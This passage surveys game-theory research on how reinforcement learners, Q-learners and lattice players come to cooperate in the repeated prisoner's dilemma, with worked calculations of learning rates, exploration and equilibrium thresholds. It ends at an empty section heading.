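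*Do Irregular Grids make a Difference* (Flache and Hegselmann, 2001) gives the learners' decision rules and uses a simplified version of the model with 16 actors of equal need. The payoff is 1 for receiving help without giving it, 0.75 for mutual help, 0 for mutual refusal, and −0.25 for giving help without receiving it. Each learner follows the Bush-Mosteller rule with an aspiration of 0.375, halfway between the best and worst payoffs, and the highest possible learning rate, l = 1.

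At this learning rate, if the players' moves differ in a round, both players' probability of cooperating falls to zero. Both then defect, which disappoints them and raises the probability to 0.6. If their moves match again, it rises to 0.84, and so on. After each mismatch, the pair has about a 31% chance of never having another.

A learner uses a single probability of cooperating with all its neighbours. If three neighbours help it and a fourth refuses, it stops helping any of them. It may then refuse the next neighbour it meets, which may stop helping others too. A rational egoist in the 1998 model works out the condition for each neighbour separately, so it has no reason to punish one neighbour for what another did. If the learners in the 1999 comparison also used a single probability, this would help explain why their networks were fragile.

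Learners decide whether to move by a similar process of trial and error. A learner estimates what one interaction is worth from its past payoffs, giving the latest payoff twice the weight of the earlier average. To value each empty cell within reach, it multiplies this estimate by the number of neighbours it would have there. It moves if the best cell has a higher estimated value than its present one, or if its present payoff is below a second aspiration level, equal to the payoff from mutual cooperation with half the possible number of neighbours. Learners survey the cells around them but do not reason about anyone's strategy. Zeggelink, de Vos and Elsas (2000), in *Reciprocal altruism and group formation*, object that the 1999 model makes very strong assumptions about the information available to all players.

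### What the comparison shows about speed

Flache and Hegselmann concluded in 1999 that learners formed fewer and weaker support relationships. Of the four meanings set out earlier, this result concerns how much cooperation there is and how well it lasts. The description of learners as "slower" is a later interpretation, and the result does not establish how many rounds either kind of player needed.

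The later reading has a plausible mechanism. Flache and Hegselmann observe in 2001 that two learners are more likely to lock in to cooperation the longer they interact, and that migration can separate them before they do. With the 1998 model's migration chances, a pair can expect about ten periods before either player has an opportunity to leave at 5%, and fewer than four at 15%. Rational egoists can use all of that time because they are assumed to cooperate from the start. Slow learning could therefore show up as a shortage of stable networks, even if nobody measured how long each network took to form.

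The 2001 article shows one pair of learners that locked in at about round 120. Under the article's rule and settings, however, more than nine in ten pairs should have their last mismatch within 20 rounds, and almost none should take as long as 120. The article has no rational players to compare with the learners. Its main finding about speed is that actors on a hexagonal grid, where a stable cluster needs at least seven of them, took longer to settle than actors on a rectangular grid, where four are enough.

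Flache and Macy (2006), in *Learning and Framing in Social Exchange*, view learners more favourably, arguing that simple reinforcement may lead people out of social traps more effectively than more sophisticated decision rules. The two positions are compatible because Flache and Macy consider partners who stay together, whereas learners on the grid can leave before their results happen to improve.

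### Learners that stop learning

In 2000 Hegselmann and Flache compared rational and adaptive players across all possible payoffs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This account follows Axelrod's description of their study in a commentary in the same journal issue. For rational players, they worked out when grim trigger and tit for tat can sustain cooperation. For adaptive players, they used a rule in the Bush-Mosteller tradition with an unusual addition that makes a player stop learning and commit to an action once the propensity to choose it becomes high enough.

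Rational players can sustain cooperation through grim trigger or tit for tat if δ is high enough. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the thresholds are 1/2 and 2/3. Cooperation between learners depends instead on whether mutual cooperation satisfies them and mutual defection does not. Either kind of player can therefore succeed where the other fails. With the same payoffs and δ = 0.2, rational players cannot sustain cooperation, but learners with an aspiration of 2 can. If the payoffs are instead T = 4, R = 3.5, P = 3 and S = 0, grim trigger works once δ reaches 1/2, but learners with an aspiration of 2, midway between S and T, are satisfied with the 3 they get from mutual defection and may keep defecting.

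The stopping rule changes what "lasting" cooperation means. An ordinary Bush-Mosteller learner always keeps some chance of defecting. Suppose two learners in the running example have both reached a 0.99 probability of cooperating. If they continue to learn, the chance that neither ever defects again is about 92% at l = 0.5 and 53% at l = 1/16. If they instead stop learning at 0.99 and commit to cooperating, the chance is 100%, and the round in which the pair locks in gives an exact time to cooperation.

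Commitment can also make a bad outcome permanent. Two learners with l = 0.5 who start at 0.5 need six matching rounds in a row to exceed a bar of 0.9 for cooperating, which happens about 6% of the time. Three mismatches in a row take them past the same bar for defecting, which happens about 4% of the time. They would then defect forever, although neither is satisfied with the result. Raising the bar to 0.99 makes this very rare, because it would take six mismatches in a row, which has a chance of about nine in a million. The lock-in therefore depends as much on the level of the bar as on what the players have learned.

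### Axelrod's objection to learning rules

Axelrod doubted that such models could support general conclusions, because the success of a learning rule depends heavily on its details and on the other players. Several learning rules, some quite sophisticated, had entered his two computer tournaments, and none did very well. Most began by mixing cooperation and defection until they had enough experience of each. Some opponents retaliated against the early defections. Others could not interpret the mixture and stopped cooperating for a while, and the learning rule then learned to defect too. In Axelrod's view, it is hard to design a learning rule that works with many different strategies and "not just with twins of oneself".

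The first problem can be serious against grim trigger. A Bush-Mosteller learner with l = 0.5 that starts with a 0.5 probability of cooperating has only about a 9% chance of never defecting. Otherwise, its first defection ends cooperation permanently.

The objection is much weaker when both players are learners of this kind. Neither tries to interpret the other's moves, so a random mixture cannot confuse them. If mutual defection disappoints them, both become more likely to cooperate, which is the opposite of the spiral Axelrod describes. His point about early mixing still holds, since two learners who start at 0.5 make different moves in half of their first rounds, and each mismatch sets them back. The spiral can also return if their aspirations are so low that mutual defection satisfies them.

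Later work with a different learning rule suggests that pairing a learner with another learner is not enough to produce cooperation. In *Emergence of Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma between Reinforcement Learners*, Torii, Hidaka and Masumi (2014) studied pairs who favour the action that has brought them the larger total reward, giving older rewards less weight. They calculated long-run behaviour directly for learners who remember the last seven rounds, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Mutual defection was the most common outcome when a reward's weight fell each round to less than about 0.66 of its previous value. Above that figure, mutual cooperation was the most common.

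Long memories help because the totals reinforce a repeated action in proportion to its payoff. With a weight of 0.8 and the main settings used by Torii and colleagues, a learner has a less than one in 10,000 chance of defecting after seven rounds of mutual cooperation. After seven rounds of mutual defection, it has about a 4% chance of cooperating. Pairs are therefore much more likely to leave mutual defection than mutual cooperation.

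### Beliefs that look one round ahead

A player can reason more than these learners do and cooperate less. Consider a belief learner, which keeps a record of the other player's moves, uses it to estimate the chance *q* that the other will cooperate next, and chooses the action with the higher expected payoff in that round. Because defection dominates, this player always defects. What it expects to gain by defecting rather than cooperating is

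q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S),

which is positive for every value of *q* and equals 1 in the running example.

Even if this player could predict the other's next move perfectly, it would still defect, because it ignores how its own move will affect later rounds. Two such players defect in every round. Torii and colleagues likewise describe mutual defection as a frequent result of belief learning.

A reward-driven learner does not have this problem, since it never compares the two actions in this way, but a player that does can exploit it. Suppose a slow Bush-Mosteller learner with an aspiration of 2 meets a belief learner in the running example. The belief learner always defects. Both actions then give the reward-driven learner less than its aspiration, so it keeps switching between them, and its probability of cooperating settles near 0.41. On average the belief learner earns about 2.24 per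 round and the reward-driven learner about 0.59, less than the 1 it would get by always defecting.

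## Q-learning in pairs, 1996 to 2026

Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan described Q-learning in 1992. Unlike belief learners and Bush-Mosteller learners, Q-learners compare actions by their value over all later rounds, which they estimate from experience alone. Two Q-learners might therefore discover the benefit of lasting cooperation, which strategic players can calculate in advance.

Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites published an early study of pairs of Q-learners in 1996. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, count it among the works that consider cooperation between independent learners unlikely. But their own simulations, in which pairs needed about a million rounds to cooperate, suggest that Sandholm and Crites saw little cooperation because they used too few rounds and too little exploration. Economists have since joined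 the debate because such algorithms might learn to keep prices high if firms let them set prices.

### The update and the exploration rule

A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) is its estimate of the total discounted payoff from taking action *a* in situation *s* and choosing the best-rated action from then on. After each round, the learner changes the entry for the action it has just taken:

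new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α · [payoff + δ · max Q(s′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the situation the learner now faces, and max Q(s′) is the higher of its two estimates there. The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the value from the latest experience replaces the old estimate, and at α = 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way toward that value.

The learner usually takes the action it rates higher, but it must sometimes try the other one to check whether its estimate is still right. Under the usual rule, called ε-greedy, it explores with a fixed probability ε. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, define ε as the probability of taking the lower-rated action. Barfuss and Meylahn instead define it as the probability of choosing at random between the two actions, so their learner takes the lower-rated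 one with probability ε/2.

A learner with no memory of the last round has two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Like a Bush-Mosteller learner, it cannot make its move depend on what the other player did. A learner that sees the last round has eight estimates, two for each of the situations CC, CD, DC and DD, with its own move written first. It can learn any of the 16 strategies that give a fixed reply to each situation. These include tit for tat, win-stay lose-shift, and a version of grim trigger that returns to cooperation if both players happen to cooperate in the same round.

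### Several updates by hand

In the running example, two learners see the last round, with δ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. Their starting estimates are those that would be right against a partner who moves at random. Defecting against such a partner earns 2.5 per round on average, for a discounted total of 25, and cooperating once lowers that total by 1. Both learners therefore start with estimates of 25 for defecting and 24 for cooperating in every situation. Both have just defected, and neither explores.

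| Round | Moves | Update | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, D | Q(DD, D) = 25 + 0.1 · (1 + 0.9 · 25 − 25) | 24.85 |
| 7 | D, D | Same entry, after six more falls | 23.98 |
| 8 | C, C | Q(DD, C) = 24 + 0.1 · (3 + 0.9 · 25 − 24) | 24.15 |
| 9 | D, D | Q(CC, D) = 25 + 0.1 · (1 + 0.9 · 24.15 − 25) | 24.77 |
| 21 | D, D | Q(CC, D), after six more falls | 23.93 |
| 22 | C, C | Q(DD, C) continues to rise | 24.51 |

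Mutual defection yields less than the learners estimate, so their estimate for defecting falls until, after round 7, cooperating looks better, and they cooperate in round 8. After mutual cooperation they still rate defecting higher, so they defect in round 9 and alternate between the two outcomes until round 21. By then their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation has dropped below 24 as well, and from round 22 they cooperate every time. Their estimates for CD and DC have not changed and are still higher for defecting, so both learners now play win-stay, lose-shift.

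High starting estimates play the same role as the aspiration level in the Bush-Mosteller model, because they make mutual defection turn out worse than the agents expect. If all the estimates start at 0 instead, mutual defection's payoff of 1 is better than expected. The estimate for defecting then climbs towards 10 while the estimate for cooperating stays at 0, and without exploration the pair defects forever.

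In the same calculation, lasting cooperation begins in round 7 at α = 0.5, in round 22 at α = 0.1, after about 200 rounds at α = 0.01 and after about 2,000 at α = 0.001. For small α, reducing α to a tenth makes learning to cooperate take about ten times as long. The slowdown is far milder than in the Bush-Mosteller model because these two learners move steadily towards cooperation, without needing a run of lucky outcomes.

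### What a second learner changes

If a single Q-learner in a fixed environment keeps trying every action often enough and its learning rate falls at a suitable pace, its estimates are guaranteed to converge to the correct values, and it learns the best strategy. Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a learner in a labyrinth. The walls do not move, so an action taken in a given place always has the same chances of leading to each other place.

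A fixed strategy such as grim trigger is a labyrinth in this sense. With δ = 0.9, cooperating after mutual cooperation is worth 30 against grim trigger and defecting is worth 13, and a learner will eventually learn both values. If the partner is also learning, it may have switched to constant defection in the meantime, so that cooperating is worth 9 and defecting 10. The learner's estimates are then wrong, and by the time it corrects them the partner may have changed again, partly in response to the learner's own moves. No single table of estimates is correct for all of the partner's strategies, so the proof for one learner no longer applies.

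A single learner in a maze has one best total payoff to find, but two learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may settle into either a cooperative or an uncooperative equilibrium, if they settle at all. Research on pairs therefore has to establish which strategies can last and which of those the learners reach.

### Strategies that two learners can settle on

Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, had the players learn in turns, so that neither faced a partner who was learning at the same time. One player learns its best strategy against a fixed partner, then the partner learns its best strategy against that one, and so on. Usui and Ueda checked whether each of the 16 strategies is the unique best reply to itself in all four situations.

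Only three strategies pass. Always defecting passes at every δ. Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift pass above the same δ thresholds as for strategic players, which are 1/3 and 1/2 respectively in the running example. Tit for tat generally fails, for the same reason it is not subgame perfect. The table gives the value of cooperating and of defecting in each situation when δ = 0.9 and both players use the strategy named.

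| Last round | Always defect: C / D | Grim trigger: C / D | Win-stay, lose-shift: C / D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 9 / 10 | 30 / 13 | 30 / 29.2 |
| CD | 9 / 10 | 9 / 10 | 25.2 / 28 |
| DC | 9 / 10 | 9 / 10 | 25.2 / 28 |
| DD | 9 / 10 | 9 / 10 | 30 / 29.2 |

After mutual cooperation, cooperating is worth 17 more than defecting under grim trigger, but only 0.8 more under win-stay, lose-shift, where the partner returns to cooperation after one round of mutual defection. The smaller gap makes it much easier for a learner to misjudge which action is better.

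Exploration makes the conditions stricter. Barfuss and Meylahn derived the thresholds for learners that keep exploring, and their formulas give these values in the running example:

| Exploration rate ε | Grim trigger requires δ above | Win-stay, lose-shift requires δ above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | Impossible |

Grim trigger survives more exploration, but it produces little cooperation between exploring learners. At ε = 0.01, one of the learners defects by chance about once in 100 rounds, and the pair returns to cooperation only when both cooperate by chance in the same round, about once in 40,000. Both therefore cooperate in only about 0.25% of rounds, compared with about 98% for two players using win-stay, lose-shift. This is why Barfuss and Meylahn treat win-stay, lose-shift as the only robustly cooperative outcome.

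In Usui and Ueda's analysis, each player fully finds its best reply before the other begins to learn, so the analysis has no learning rate and does not estimate how long cooperation takes to emerge. It identifies the possible end points, but the chance of reaching each one depends on how the players actually learn.

### Learners with no memory

Dolgopolov (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out the long-run behaviour of learners that do not observe the previous round. Each learner keeps one estimate for each of its two actions, uses no discount factor, and moves the estimate for the action it takes towards the payoff it receives. His formulas describe the outcome that remains as the learners' experimentation becomes very rare.

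Two states in the running example can last if the learners don't experiment. In one, both players defect, with estimates of 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. In the other, both cooperate, with estimates of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A learner in the second state would earn 4 by defecting, but its estimate for defecting is still 1 because it comes from rounds when both players defected.

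The long-run outcome depends on which state is easier to leave. One player can disturb cooperation alone by trying defection, which earns it 4 and lowers its partner's estimate for cooperating. To leave defection, both players must try cooperating in the same round, because a lone cooperator gets 0 and learns nothing in favour of cooperating. Under the ε-greedy rule, the probability that one player experiments alone is proportional to ε, and the probability that both experiment together is proportional to ε². As ε shrinks, joint experiments become far rarer than single ones, and the pair defects almost all the time at every learning rate.

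The result can change under logit exploration, in which a learner is less likely to try an action the lower it rates that action. A cooperator rates defecting 2 points below cooperating. A defector rates cooperating only 1 point below defecting, but both defectors must try cooperating at the same time, so their gaps add up to 2. If one such joint experiment is enough to make cooperating look at least as good as defecting, the two states are equally hard to leave.

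One joint experiment is enough if α is at least 1/3, since a payoff of 3 then raises the estimate for cooperating from 0 to 1 or more. At α = 0.1 it rises only to 0.3, and the pair needs four joint experiments. The gaps over those four rounds add up to about 4.6, well above 2, so defection wins. In general, for two learners with the same settings, cooperation wins when

2 · [(P − q₁) + (P − q₂) + …] < R − P,

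where q₁, q₂ and so on are the estimates for cooperating before each joint experiment, up to the last one required.

The running example has P = 1, which is on the boundary. With α of 1/3 or more, both outcomes can occur in the long run, and with a smaller α only defection can. If P were 0.9, cooperation would be the long-run outcome whenever α exceeded 1/4, while at any P above 1 defection would be the long-run outcome at every α. A larger learning rate thus helps cooperation in this model, but only under logit exploration. One slow learner can prevent cooperation however fast its partner learns.

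Dolgopolov points out that his condition uses different payoffs from the grim trigger threshold, the standard condition for strategic players. His condition does not depend on T, whereas the threshold does not depend on S. A small change in T could therefore end cooperation between strategic players without affecting these learners. His results do not include the number of rounds needed to reach cooperation. The wait must become very long as experiments become rare, because a pair that starts in defection can leave it only when both learners experiment in the same round.

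### A proof for learners that share a table

Bertrand and colleagues proved that learners that see the last round can move from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift. As in the hand calculation, the learners first start to cooperate after mutual defection, which makes them alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. They then stop defecting after mutual cooperation.

The proof assumes self-play, meaning that one table of estimates chooses the moves of both players. The learners must start by rating defection higher in every situation, and their last moves must both have been defections. Three conditions on the starting estimates then ensure that each step happens. In the running example with δ = 0.9, they are approximately these:

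- The estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must exceed 10, the value of defecting forever, so that mutual defection eventually looks worse.
- That same estimate must be below 19.5, and the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation must be above 19.5 and above the one for defecting after mutual defection. The figure of 19.5 is what defecting after mutual cooperation is worth if the pair keeps alternating.
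- The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation must be below 30, its true value under steady cooperation, so that it rises once the pair cooperates.

Without exploration, any starting estimates that meet these conditions lead to win-stay, lose-shift, and each stage takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. In simulations by Bertrand and colleagues, starting estimates that broke one of the conditions did not lead to that strategy. But the conditions are not necessary. In the hand calculation, the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection started at 24, well above 19.5, and the pair still learned to cooperate.

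A designer who knows the payoffs can set such estimates directly. Otherwise, Bertrand and colleagues suggest letting the learners move at random at first, which would give the estimates of 25 and 24 used above.

With exploration, the guarantee holds only with high probability and requires both α and ε to be small. Exploratory moves change estimates that should stay fixed during each stage, and small steps keep those changes small. The formal result is also weaker than the title suggests, because it guarantees only that the learners reach either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating strategy within on the order of 1/α rounds. Two players who alternate in the running example average 2 per round, no better than two tit for tat players after a mistake.

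The simulations were more favourable to cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 pairs for 2,000 rounds at each combination of α and ε, with δ = 0.6 and optimistic starting estimates. Smaller values of α and ε produced more cooperation, and no pair cooperated at ε = 0.2. In this model, a larger learning rate makes pairs less likely to reach cooperation, though those that do get there faster. A small neural network trained by a related method also reached win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 iterations.

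Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their proof depends on self-play, in which both players share one table. This is a substantial assumption because two learners with separate tables receive different payoffs whenever their moves differ, so their estimates can diverge and one may learn to exploit the other. The paper cites Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations as evidence that separate learners still cooperate most of the time, although they keep switching between strategies.

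### The map of learning rate and discount factor

Ding and colleagues gave each of two learners its own table and varied α and δ across their whole range. They set T = 1.2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2, with an exploration rate of 0.01 during the measured rounds, and averaged 50 runs for each combination. The map has three regions:

| Region | Learning rate α | Discount factor δ | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
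| I | Low | High | Both cooperate in most rounds, using win-stay, lose-shift |
| II | High | Low | Both almost always defect |
| III | Low | Low | Mostly mutual defection, with some mutual cooperation |

Region III includes combinations of α and δ at which no strategic player would cooperate. With these payoffs, grim trigger supports cooperation only when δ is at least 1/6, yet the learners cooperate in some rounds at α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1. They tend to return to cooperation after both have defected, but do not sustain it.

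Near the boundary between Regions I and II, one learner may always cooperate even though the other alternates between cooperating and defecting. Ding and colleagues see this tolerance as a warning that cooperation is about to fail, because tolerating defection makes it profitable.

They derived the boundary of Region I from two comparisons. The first is between retaliating against a defection, which leads back to steady cooperation, and tolerating it. In the running example, retaliating is worth 1 + 3δ/(1 − δ) and tolerating is worth 3/(1 − δ²). The two are equal at δ = 1/2, and above that value retaliation is better. The second comparison concerns the exploiter. It asks whether one unexpected defection by the tolerant partner lowers the exploiter's estimate for defecting to the value of steady cooperation. This gives

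α = b/(1 + b − δ²),

where b is (T − R)/(R − P), in games where P − S equals T − R. In the running example b is 0.5, so at δ = 0.9 the formula places the boundary at α = 0.72.

Ding and colleagues offer these comparisons as a conjecture, supported mainly by the match between the resulting lines and the simulated map at b = 0.2. At that value of b, they put the lower limit on δ at 0.57, although win-stay, lose-shift is already an equilibrium when δ is above 0.2. A cooperative equilibrium can therefore exist over a wide range of δ where these learners do not keep to it. The two limits are equal in the running example only because of its particular payoffs.

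The values for win-stay, lose-shift in the table above show one reason why a large learning rate α hurts. Suppose two learners in the running example have settled on that strategy and one defects by accident. The other receives 0, and its estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation falls from 30 to 30 − 4.8α. At α = 0.1 the new estimate is 29.5, still above the 29.2 for defecting. At α = 0.5 it is 27.6, so the learner defects the next time both have cooperated. Any α above 1/6 lets a single accident cause more defections in this way. The pair can still recover, because further mutual defections lower the estimate for defecting.

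Ding and colleagues discarded the first four million rounds of each run before measuring, so their map shows where cooperation lasts but not how soon it begins. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes the two-player case with the same three regions. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) models learners that also respond to reputation, and cooperation again appears only when α is small and δ is large.

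### How random fluctuations help

Barfuss and Meylahn asked how much of the cooperation between two learners comes from chance. Their learners used Expected SARSA, which is closely related to Q-learning but replaces the highest estimate for the next situation with an average that accounts for the learner's own exploration. The payoffs were R = 1 and P = 0, with T = 1.5 and S = −0.2 in one version and T = 1.25 and S = −0.25 in another.

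The first analysis removed chance from the learning process. If both learners know each other's current strategy exactly and switch at once to the best reply (α = 1), at most 4 of the 256 possible starting pairs of strategies lead to win-stay, lose-shift. If they still have perfect information but adjust gradually, between 40% and 50% of random starting estimates lead to it, provided that α and ε are both below about 0.1. Above those values, more than half of the starting points lead to constant defection.

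They then reintroduced randomness by having each learner keep its strategy fixed for a batch of rounds and update it from the average outcome. A very large batch gives the learner nearly perfect information, while a batch of one round is the ordinary Q-learning described above. With batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, α = 0.3, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.99, more than 80% of 1,000 runs ended in win-stay, lose-shift.

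Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that the three equilibria differ in how well they withstand random changes in the estimates. In their simulations, the shares of pairs using grim trigger or constant defection first rose and then fell, while the share using win-stay, lose-shift kept rising. These changes seem to move pairs out of the other two equilibria more often than out of the cooperative one, which resembles stochastic collusion in the Bush-Mosteller model. For Q-learners, however, the evidence comes from simulation, and Barfuss and Meylahn say that a formal account of these fluctuations is still missing.

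The 80% figure is the share of runs in which both learners hold the cooperative strategy, not the share of rounds in which both cooperate. At ε = 0.1, two players using win-stay, lose-shift both cooperate in about 82% of rounds, because their exploratory moves keep interrupting cooperation.

Agents that learned from single rounds took on the order of a million rounds to reach a high level of cooperation, while agents that learned from batches took on the order of 100,000. An agent that updates every 4,096 rounds revises its strategy only about 25 times in 100,000 rounds. Part of the tenfold difference may be due to other settings, because Barfuss and Meylahn's single-round example used a lower learning rate (α = 0.1) and a lower exploration rate (ε = 0.01) than the batch example.

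They also varied the settings and recorded when 40% of runs had reached win-stay, lose-shift. Larger learning rates made this happen sooner across the range they tested, but in some cases reduced the final level of cooperation. An exploration rate of 0.3 gave little cooperation, while a very low one slowed learning. There is thus a trade-off between fast learning and reliable cooperation, although intermediate settings gave a good amount of both.

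### Why the models disagree

The effect of a larger learning rate depends on the model:

| Study | What each learner sees | Time to cooperation | Effect of a larger α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usui and Ueda | The last round | Not modelled | Not modelled |
| Dolgopolov | Nothing | Not given | Can help under logit exploration, no effect under ε-greedy |
| Bertrand and colleagues | The last round, with a shared table | Of the order of 1/α rounds | Faster, but less likely to succeed |
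| Ding and colleagues | The last round | Not given | Hurts |
| Barfuss and Meylahn | The last round | About 1,000,000 rounds, or 100,000 with batches | Faster, but sometimes less cooperation |

Much of the disagreement about α comes from differences in what the learners remember. Learners that don't see the last round cannot punish a defection, so they reach cooperation only when both happen to try it at the same time. A large α lets a few of these joint experiments change their estimates. The fast Bush-Mosteller learners also needed large steps to reach cooperation. Learners that see the last round can protect cooperation by retaliating, but one accident can overturn a small difference between their estimates. A small α makes this less likely.

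The studies also differ in how much randomness they allow. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) reviews work showing that Q-learning from infinitely large batches amounts to each player choosing its best reply to the other's current strategy. Usui and Ueda analyse this limiting case and find that win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium. This is compatible with Barfuss and Meylahn's findings that perfectly informed players almost never reach that equilibrium and that noisy learners usually do.

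Starting estimates and exploration can matter even more than the learning rate. The hand calculation and Barfuss and Meylahn's million-round example both used α = 0.1, with similar discount factors. In the hand calculation, the two learners began with identical, optimistic estimates and never explored, so they always made the same move and cooperated permanently from round 22. Barfuss and Meylahn's learners began with different random estimates and kept exploring. Many of them first settled on constant defection or grim trigger, and left those strategies only by chance.

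## Learners on grids and networks, 1992 to 2026

Each of the Q-learners above had a single partner. A player on a lattice has several neighbours and usually makes the same move towards all of them, as the learners on Flache and Hegselmann's grid did, so it cannot punish a defecting neighbour without also hurting the ones that cooperate. But in 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May showed that cooperation can survive on a lattice even among players who have no memory and never retaliate.

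### Copying the best neighbour

Each cell of the lattice holds one player, who either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects against all of them. In each round, players add up their payoffs from these games. Each player then adopts the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours, with all players updating simultaneously. *Evolutionary Dynamics* (Nowak, 2006) describes a version in which each player has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones.

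Suppose these players receive the running example's payoffs, and a long straight boundary separates a region of cooperators from a region of defectors.

| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Defecting neighbours | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator one row behind the boundary | 8 | 0 | 24 |
| Cooperator at the boundary | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Defector at the boundary | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| Defector one row behind the boundary | 0 | 8 | 8 |

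The cooperator at the boundary earns less than the defector facing it, but it keeps cooperating because its best-scoring neighbour is the cooperator behind it, which scores 24. The defector has no neighbour scoring more than 17, so it keeps defecting, and the boundary doesn't move.

Cooperators survive only in a large enough cluster. A two-by-two block in a world of defectors disappears in one round, since each member earns 9 and has defecting neighbours who earn 14. A three-by-three block survives because its central member earns 24 and the other eight copy it. A lone defector among cooperators earns 32 and converts its eight neighbours, but the resulting block of nine defectors grows no further.

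Nowak uses simpler payoffs, with R = 1, S = 0, P barely above 0 and various values of T. A cooperator at a straight boundary earns 5 and the defector facing it earns 3T, so cooperators advance there if T is below 5/3. A defector at the corner of a block of defectors earns 5T. If T is above 8/5, this is more than the 8 that a cooperator earns when surrounded by other cooperators, so defectors advance from the corners. Both conditions hold at T = 1.65, where clusters of cooperators grow, collide and break up without end, yet on a 100 by 100 lattice the share of cooperators stays close to 30% from most starting patterns. Cooperators dominate at lower values of T and defectors at higher ones, and in both ranges the final share depends strongly on the starting pattern.

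According to Szabó and Fáth's review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, the players in Nowak and May's original model also played against themselves. This adds 1 to every cooperator's score and moves the range in which cooperators and defectors both advance to between 1.8 and 2. *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games* (2023) uses the same range on grids of up to 999 by 999 cells.

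Because players copy only their immediate neighbours, cooperation can spread by at most one cell per round. If T is below 3/2, a two-by-two block of cooperators grows to four by four, then six by six, and would take about 50 rounds to fill a 100-by-100 lattice of defectors. At T = 1.65, the share of cooperators settles while the pattern keeps changing. Nowak notes that the pattern must eventually repeat, since the lattice has finitely many states, but that this could take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

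### The same boundary without copying

A learner that relies only on its own payoffs doesn't see that its neighbour earned 24. The cooperator at the boundary in the table gets 15 from eight games, an average of 1.875. A Bush-Mosteller learner in that position with an aspiration of 2 is dissatisfied and becomes less likely to cooperate. The defector facing it averages 2.125, which is above the aspiration, so it becomes more likely to defect. Copying held the boundary in place, but under this rule the cooperators along it start to defect.

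A Q-learner, which compares the two actions, has an even clearer incentive to defect. If the cooperator at the boundary defects for one round, it earns 23 instead of 15. Its neighbours may respond later, but each responds to several players at once, so the effect of one player's move is hard to detect.

How far these results apply to people depends on whether people copy successful neighbours. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* cites behavioural experiments in which imitation could account for about 62% of strategy choices. It also cites more recent experiments in which people often responded to what others did and paid less attention to what others earned, which Nowak and May's players need to know.

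### Copying only when dissatisfied

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Win-stay-lose-learn promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, kept the copying but restricted it to players who are doing badly. Each player has four neighbours and an aspiration level *A* per neighbour. If its total payoff reaches 4*A*, it keeps its strategy. Otherwise it picks one neighbour at random and copies that neighbour's strategy with probability

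1 / (1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff)/0.1]).

A player almost always copies a neighbour who earns 0.5 more and almost never one who earns 0.5 less. Liu and colleagues set R = 1 and P = S = 0, and used lattices from 100 by 100 to 400 by 400 cells. With half the players cooperating at the start, they found these final shares of cooperators:

| Aspiration per neighbour | Temptation T | Final share of cooperators |
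|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any value | 50% |
| 0.2 | Any value | 47% |
| 0.4 | Up to 1.6 | 70% |
| 0.6 | Up to 1.2 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.8 | Even slightly above 1 | Cooperation fails |
| 2 or more | Above 1.05 | None |

At *A* = 0 everyone is satisfied and nothing changes. At *A* = 0.2 the only cooperators who switch at the start are those with four defecting neighbours, about 3% of all players. In both cases the final share of cooperators mostly reflects the starting share, so it is little evidence of whether cooperation can spread.

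Cooperation does spread at *A* = 0.6, where a player needs a payoff of 2.4 to be satisfied. A cooperator gets this much only with at least three cooperating neighbours. A defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 2T, so it is dissatisfied and can switch to cooperation when T is below 1.2. Once T reaches 1.2, such defectors are satisfied and keep defecting, and cooperation drops abruptly.

Small clusters can also grow under this rule. Suppose *A* = 0.4 and T = 1.5, and a two-by-two block of cooperators sits among defectors. Each member earns 2, above the required 1.6, while the defectors next to the block earn 1.5. Each of these defectors has a one in four chance of picking its cooperating neighbour, and if it does, it copies that neighbour about 99% of the time. Liu and colleagues found that such a block can end up dominating the lattice.

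Win-stay-lose-learn therefore requires less information about others, but a dissatisfied player still has to know what a neighbour earned. It also works over a narrower range of aspirations than the two-player Bush-Mosteller model, where any level between P and R eventually leads to cooperation. Here P is 0 and R is 1, but an aspiration of 0.8 is already too high.

### A peak at round 100

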